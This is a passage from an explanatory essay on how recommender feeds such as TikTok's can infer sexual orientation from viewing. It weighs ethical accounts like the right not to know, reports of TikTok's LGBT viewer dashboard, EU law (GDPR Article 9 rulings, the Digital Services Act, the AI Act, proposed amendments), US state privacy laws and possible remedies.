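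It deals less well with Nadia's feed. The company could reply that it has predicted only which videos she will finish, and that these predictions are reliable enough for choosing videos. The right to challenge an inference would not help her much either, since she does not know whether it is true. Requiring the company to justify its inferences in advance would protect her better, because that protection does not depend on what she knows or does.

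### The right not to know

The remaining account comes from medicine. People whose parent has Huntington's disease, an incurable inherited brain disorder, can take a test that shows whether they will develop it, and many choose not to. Under the Council of Europe's 1997 convention on human rights and biomedicine, doctors should respect the wishes of people who do not want to be told about their health.

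On this view, Nadia has an interest in working out her sexuality herself, at her own pace, or in leaving the question alone. Susser and colleagues quote the philosopher T. M. Scanlon, who wants to choose the pictures on his own walls even if an expert would choose better ones. Someone might similarly prefer to come to understand herself on her own, even if she could be given a faster and more accurate answer.

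Harari's imaginary party, where friends watch a device display each person's orientation, clearly violates this interest. An app that sent Nadia the message "You may be bisexual" would violate it too. Her actual feed contains no such message, and she remains free to think she just likes the creators. The feed pre-empts her discovery only if she takes it as proof of her orientation, which she might do if she believes TikTok's algorithm knows people better than they know themselves.

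The medical comparison also has limits. The result of a gene test does not depend on how the patient interprets it, whereas Nadia must partly decide which word fits her feelings. And few people work out their sexuality entirely alone. A friend's remark or a novel can start the process, and we don't usually think the friend or novelist has wronged anyone.

### How such a feed could widen choice

On the opposing view, the feed gives Nadia more control over her life. If nobody in her family or town talks about bisexuality, she may never have considered it a possibility. Susser and colleagues accept that people depend on their social surroundings for their options, and some of the Australians who described "algorithmic outing" valued their feeds for this reason.

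She would still be influenced without the videos. A feed full of heterosexual romance also suggests what a normal life looks like, and she would be less likely to notice its influence because she has seen such stories since childhood.

This is the best reply to all three accounts, but it depends on what else the feed contains. Videos by bisexual, lesbian and straight women who describe their doubts differently would give Nadia several ways to understand hers, rather than the only one she would get from a run of videos insisting that any woman who wonders must be bisexual. The reply also depends on nobody else seeing what she watches.

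### The list of people who watched gay videos

TikTok's list of users who watched LGBTQ+ content shows how that assumption can fail. According to The Advocate's *TikTok Tracked When Users Watched Gay Content*, which summarises the Wall Street Journal's 2023 report, TikTok sorted the videos users watched into topics such as "LGBT" and did not ask users about their orientation. Employees could use a dashboard to see the ID numbers of users associated with a topic. Some former employees said staff could also look up an ID number to see which groups of topics that user was associated with.

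Employees in the United States, Britain and Australia raised concerns in 2020 and 2021. PinkNews reports that one former employee said workers in China had access to the data and sometimes controlled who else could see it. Executives reduced access in 2021, and TikTok said it had deleted the dashboard in the United States almost a year before the Journal's report.

In its defence, TikTok told the Journal that the data showed interests, not identity. It told PinkNews that it does not "infer sensitive information such as sexual orientation or race" from what people watch. Both statements could accurately describe the software, but they would not reassure Nadia if an employee who knew her ID number looked her up, because the employee could infer what the software had not.

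The US Justice Department later made a related allegation while defending a law that threatened to ban TikTok. Hadero and Tucker (2024), in *TikTok sent sensitive data on U.S. users to parent company ByteDance*, report that the department accused the company of having an internal search tool that staff could use to gather information on users' views about subjects such as abortion and religion. TikTok replied that the government had never offered proof of its claims.

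Deleting a dashboard removes the easiest way to look someone up, but if the company keeps the viewing records and the topic labels, someone with access to both can rebuild the list.

### When viewing records count as sensitive data

The EU's main law on personal data, the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), gives extra protection to some traits. Article 9 prohibits companies from processing data that reveal ethnic origin, political opinions, religious beliefs or trade union membership, or data concerning health, sex life or sexual orientation, unless an exception applies. Gender, age and financial situation are not on the list.

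Article 9 may apply even to a company that never records sexual orientation. The EU's highest court, the Court of Justice of the European Union (CJEU), addressed indirect evidence in August 2022, in case C-184/20. A Lithuanian law required the heads of publicly funded bodies to declare their private interests, and an ethics commission published most of each declaration online, including the name of the person's spouse or partner. The name was not sensitive in itself, but readers could infer from it whether the person lived with someone of the same sex.

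Article 9 was ambiguous because it covers data "revealing" political opinions but data "concerning" sexual orientation, and "concerning" seems to require a more direct link. The court rejected that distinction. It reasoned that other parts of the GDPR treat the two words as equivalent, and that a narrow reading would defeat the purpose of protecting people from serious intrusions into their private lives. Publishing data that could indirectly disclose someone's orientation therefore counts as processing sensitive data. Inside Privacy's *Special Category Data by Inference* called this a very broad interpretation.

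Lawyers had also disagreed about whether a company must intend to infer the trait, and whether the data must be reliable evidence of it. Wachter and Mittelstadt describe one commentator's view that a pizzeria's records of deliveries to a drug treatment centre become health data only if the pizzeria means to learn about its customers' health. They object that a company can treat people differently because of a wrong or unintended inference.

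In July 2023 the CJEU largely agreed with them, in a case between Meta and Germany's competition authority (C-252/21). It held that the prohibition applies whether or not the information is correct, and whether or not the company was trying to obtain it. Advocate General Athanasios Rantos, who advised the court, had also doubted that separating interest in a subject from membership of the group concerned was relevant or always possible, according to JD Supra's *CJEU Advocate General Issues Opinion*. This undermines TikTok's distinction between interests and identity, at least as a legal defence.

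It is still unclear how far the ruling applies to a feed. The case concerned Facebook users' visits to other websites and apps, which Meta linked to their accounts. IAPP's *Is this the end of consent-less tracking by online platforms* gives gay dating sites as an example. Visiting such a site is deliberate, so it is stronger evidence of sexual orientation than a video that started playing by itself. Truth on the Market's *The CJEU's Decision in Meta's Competition Case* (2023) criticises the court for giving little guidance on when browsing data count as sensitive.

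A later ruling, C-21/23 (2024), held that orders for non-prescription medicines from an online pharmacy are health data even though the customer may have bought them for someone else. A reasonable probability that data reveal a sensitive trait can therefore be enough to make them sensitive, but the court did not say how high that probability must be. There has to be some limit, because otherwise almost any record would become sensitive once a large enough dataset linked it to such a trait. Few people would expect a streaming service to need special permission to record that someone likes Britney Spears. A company that labels videos "LGBT" and links them to the people who watch them is much more likely to be processing sensitive data.

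If Nadia's viewing record is sensitive, the company needs an exception. It cannot argue that she made the information public by watching, since the court held that even a click on a "Like" button counts only if the user knowingly chose to show it to everyone. The court also thought that personalised content did not appear necessary to provide a social network. Explicit consent is therefore the most realistic option. The court held that users can validly consent even when a platform dominates its market, but the platform must prove that they did so freely (EU Agency for Fundamental Rights, *CJEU Case C-252/21/ Judgement*, 2023).

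To ask honestly for Nadia's consent, the platform would have to tell her that her viewing might reveal her health, religion or sexuality, including things she has not recognised herself. She could give informed consent to that, as the patient does to a scan.

In 2021 Norway's data protection authority fined the dating app Grindr 65 million kroner for passing users' data to advertisers without valid consent. It reasoned that the data was indirect evidence of users' sexual orientation, because merely being a Grindr user indicates that someone belongs to a sexual minority.

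### Advertising, feeds and manipulation

Two newer EU laws regulate what companies do with such data. The Digital Services Act applies to platforms that host users' content, such as TikTok and YouTube, but not to Netflix's own catalogue. Its Article 26(3) bans advertisements selected by profiling that uses the sensitive data listed in Article 9 of the GDPR, and users cannot waive the ban by consenting. If Nadia's viewing record counts as sensitive, TikTok may not use it to show her an advertisement for a lesbian dating app. The ban does not stop TikTok from recommending a lesbian creator's videos.

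Article 38 requires platforms with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU to offer a version of each recommender that does not use profiling. The GDPR defines profiling as automated processing that evaluates a person, including by predicting their interests or behaviour, so a company cannot avoid Article 38 by saying it predicts only interests. But Article 38 does not require the version without profiling to be the default, so Nadia's feed stays the same unless she changes the setting.

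Article 5 of the AI Act, in force since February 2025, bans AI that uses subliminal, purposefully manipulative or deceptive techniques that seriously impair people's ability to make an informed decision and cause, or are likely to cause, significant harm. This ban applies whether the impairment is the aim or the effect, so it can cover some cases that a definition based on intention would miss. Article 5 also bans AI that exploits vulnerabilities due to age, disability or a person's social or economic situation, again where it causes or is likely to cause significant harm, but being unsure of one's sexuality is not among the listed vulnerabilities.

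Article 5 also bans systems that use biometric data to infer an individual's sexual orientation. The ban would probably outlaw Harari's device, which measures eye movements and blood pressure, but it does not cover ordinary viewing records.

| Rule | What it restricts | Whether it reaches a recommender that never names the trait |
|---|---|---|
| GDPR, Article 9 | Processing data that reveal a sensitive trait, even indirectly | Probably, if the videos are about the trait; unclear for weaker clues |
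| Digital Services Act, Article 26(3) | Advertisements selected by profiling with sensitive data | Advertisements only |
| Digital Services Act, Article 38 | Very large platforms that offer only a profiled feed | Yes, but the user has to switch |
| AI Act, Article 5 | Manipulation or exploitation that causes significant harm | Only in extreme cases |

The European Commission has used the Digital Services Act against TikTok, though not over trait inference. It opened formal proceedings in February 2024, partly about addictive design and the protection of minors. In February 2026 it announced a preliminary finding that the app's design broke the law, citing infinite scrolling, autoplay, notifications and the highly personalised recommender. A remedy that weakened personalisation to reduce compulsive use would also slow the feed's response to users like Nadia.

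### Proposed changes in the EU

The GDPR may change. *Explaining Digital Omnibus* (Rijo, 2026) describes amendments that the Commission proposed in November 2025 to reduce businesses' costs. National governments agreed their negotiating position on 21 October 2026, according to the Council of the EU's *Digital rulebook* (2026). The Brussels Times' *New EU data rules promise simpler compliance but raise privacy concerns* reports that talks with the European Parliament will begin only once its members have agreed their own position. Until both sides adopt a text, Article 9 stays as it is.

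The most disputed change concerns AI. The Paypers' *EU Council backs GDPR change on AI data use* reports an analysis by noyb, a privacy group founded by the activist Max Schrems. According to noyb, companies that train or use AI would generally be presumed to have a "legitimate interest" in processing personal data, so they would not need consent. Schrems warns that this could legalise personalised advertising that is now unlawful without consent, if the company uses AI to do it.

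A legitimate interest is not enough to justify processing sensitive data, so for the traits on Article 9's list, the package's effect depends mainly on another clause, which would create an exception for sensitive data in the development and operation of AI systems. Society for Computers & Law's *EU Council backs simpler data protection, cookie and cyber reporting rules* reports that governments added safeguards to the exception. If the final version covers the everyday operation of recommenders, a platform might no longer need Nadia's explicit consent. The ban on advertisements based on sensitive data is in a separate law and would still apply.

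Noyb and the law firm Lewis Silkin give conflicting accounts of another change. Noyb says governments want to narrow the definition of personal data so that user IDs would often fall outside the GDPR. Lewis Silkin's *Digital Rulebook* (2026) says governments would keep the current definition. Both may be describing the same provision. According to Lewis Silkin, a new article would clarify when data stored under a code instead of a name are personal. Such data could be personal for the company that collected them but not for an independent recipient that couldn't reasonably identify anyone. TikTok's record of Nadia would stay protected, but a copy held by another firm might not.

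The Commission also plans to propose a Digital Fairness Act in late 2026. Its 2025 public consultation covered addictive design and personalisation that exploits people's vulnerabilities. Rules on these practices could restrict the late-night quizzes without anyone having to prove that the system had inferred Nadia's orientation. Like the GDPR amendments, the proposal would not become law until Parliament and national governments agreed to it.

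### American state laws

The United States has no general federal privacy law, so protection depends on where a person lives. California's privacy law treats inferences used to build a profile of someone as personal information. In 2022 the state's attorney general said in an opinion that a business must disclose such inferences to a consumer who asks, even if the business generated them itself.

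Californians can also limit how businesses use their sensitive information, including their sexual orientation. But this right does not cover information that a business collects or processes without aiming to infer a person's characteristics. A recommender that never labels users with the trait could therefore fall outside this right in California, for the same reason the European court rejected. Colorado's rules have a similar gap because they generally require consent for sensitive inferences but define these as inferences "used to indicate" a trait.

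Maryland's law, in effect since October 2025, relies less on consent. It bans the sale of sensitive data and lets companies collect or process such data only when strictly necessary for a product or service the consumer requested. Washington State's My Health My Data Act covers health information that a company infers from other data. The state's attorney general gives the example of a retailer, evidently Target, that assigned shoppers a "pregnancy prediction score".

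California and New York passed laws in 2024 that restrict personalised feeds for minors unless a parent consents, and technology companies have challenged California's in court. Like Article 38, these laws regulate the feed itself, so they apply whether or not the system names a trait. Under them, a 16-year-old with Nadia's doubts would have to ask a parent for permission to use the feed that might help her think them through.

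### Telling the user, turning profiling off, or limiting use

The most obvious remedy, showing people what a system has inferred about them, helps them spot a mistaken age or job, but it can cause the harm it is supposed to prevent when they have not yet recognised the trait in themselves. If Nadia opens a settings page and reads "probably bisexual", the company has told her something that she did not ask to know and that may be false, and anyone who borrows her phone can read it too.

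If a company asks only some users whether they want to see a sensitive inference, the question reveals the inference. To avoid this, the company would have to ask every user in the same words, including people about whom it has inferred nothing.

A recommender may also have no such inference to show. Ellie House found no label for her sexuality in her data. To give her one, a company would have to train a model to predict orientation and run it on her account, which would create a new record that could leak. The company could instead show her which of her past views led to a recommendation. That reveals less, because she already knows what she watched, but anyone who sees her screen could still infer a good deal about her from a list headed "lesbian dramas".

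Information alone may not protect her either. Susser and colleagues argue that merely telling people they are targets of manipulation does not neutralise it, and that people would also need to know who is trying to influence them, how and why.

Users can turn profiling off without anyone having to name a trait. This works best for people who already worry about what their feed might show, such as someone who shares a tablet with his family. Nadia has less reason to do it, because she does not know what her viewing suggests and would lose the videos that interest her. She would lose less with a button that resets the feed, or with a second profile that the system keeps separate.

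Limits on how platforms use data protect people who have not recognised a trait, because those people do not have to take any action to be protected. A law could let a platform use Nadia's viewing to choose videos but forbid it to use the same records to select advertisements, set prices or let staff look her up by topic. Such a law would keep the benefit that would be lost by removing orientation from the user vectors. The ChatGPT users in Monteiro and colleagues' study made a similar distinction between using data to improve chats and using it for advertising.

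These restrictions are hard to enforce because a company that drops its "LGBT" topic can still use weaker clues about orientation to treat gay and straight users differently. Regulators could check for this by recruiting volunteers who have stated their orientation and comparing the advertisements and prices they receive. But these volunteers would already have recognised their orientation, so the check could miss differences in how the company treats people who have not.
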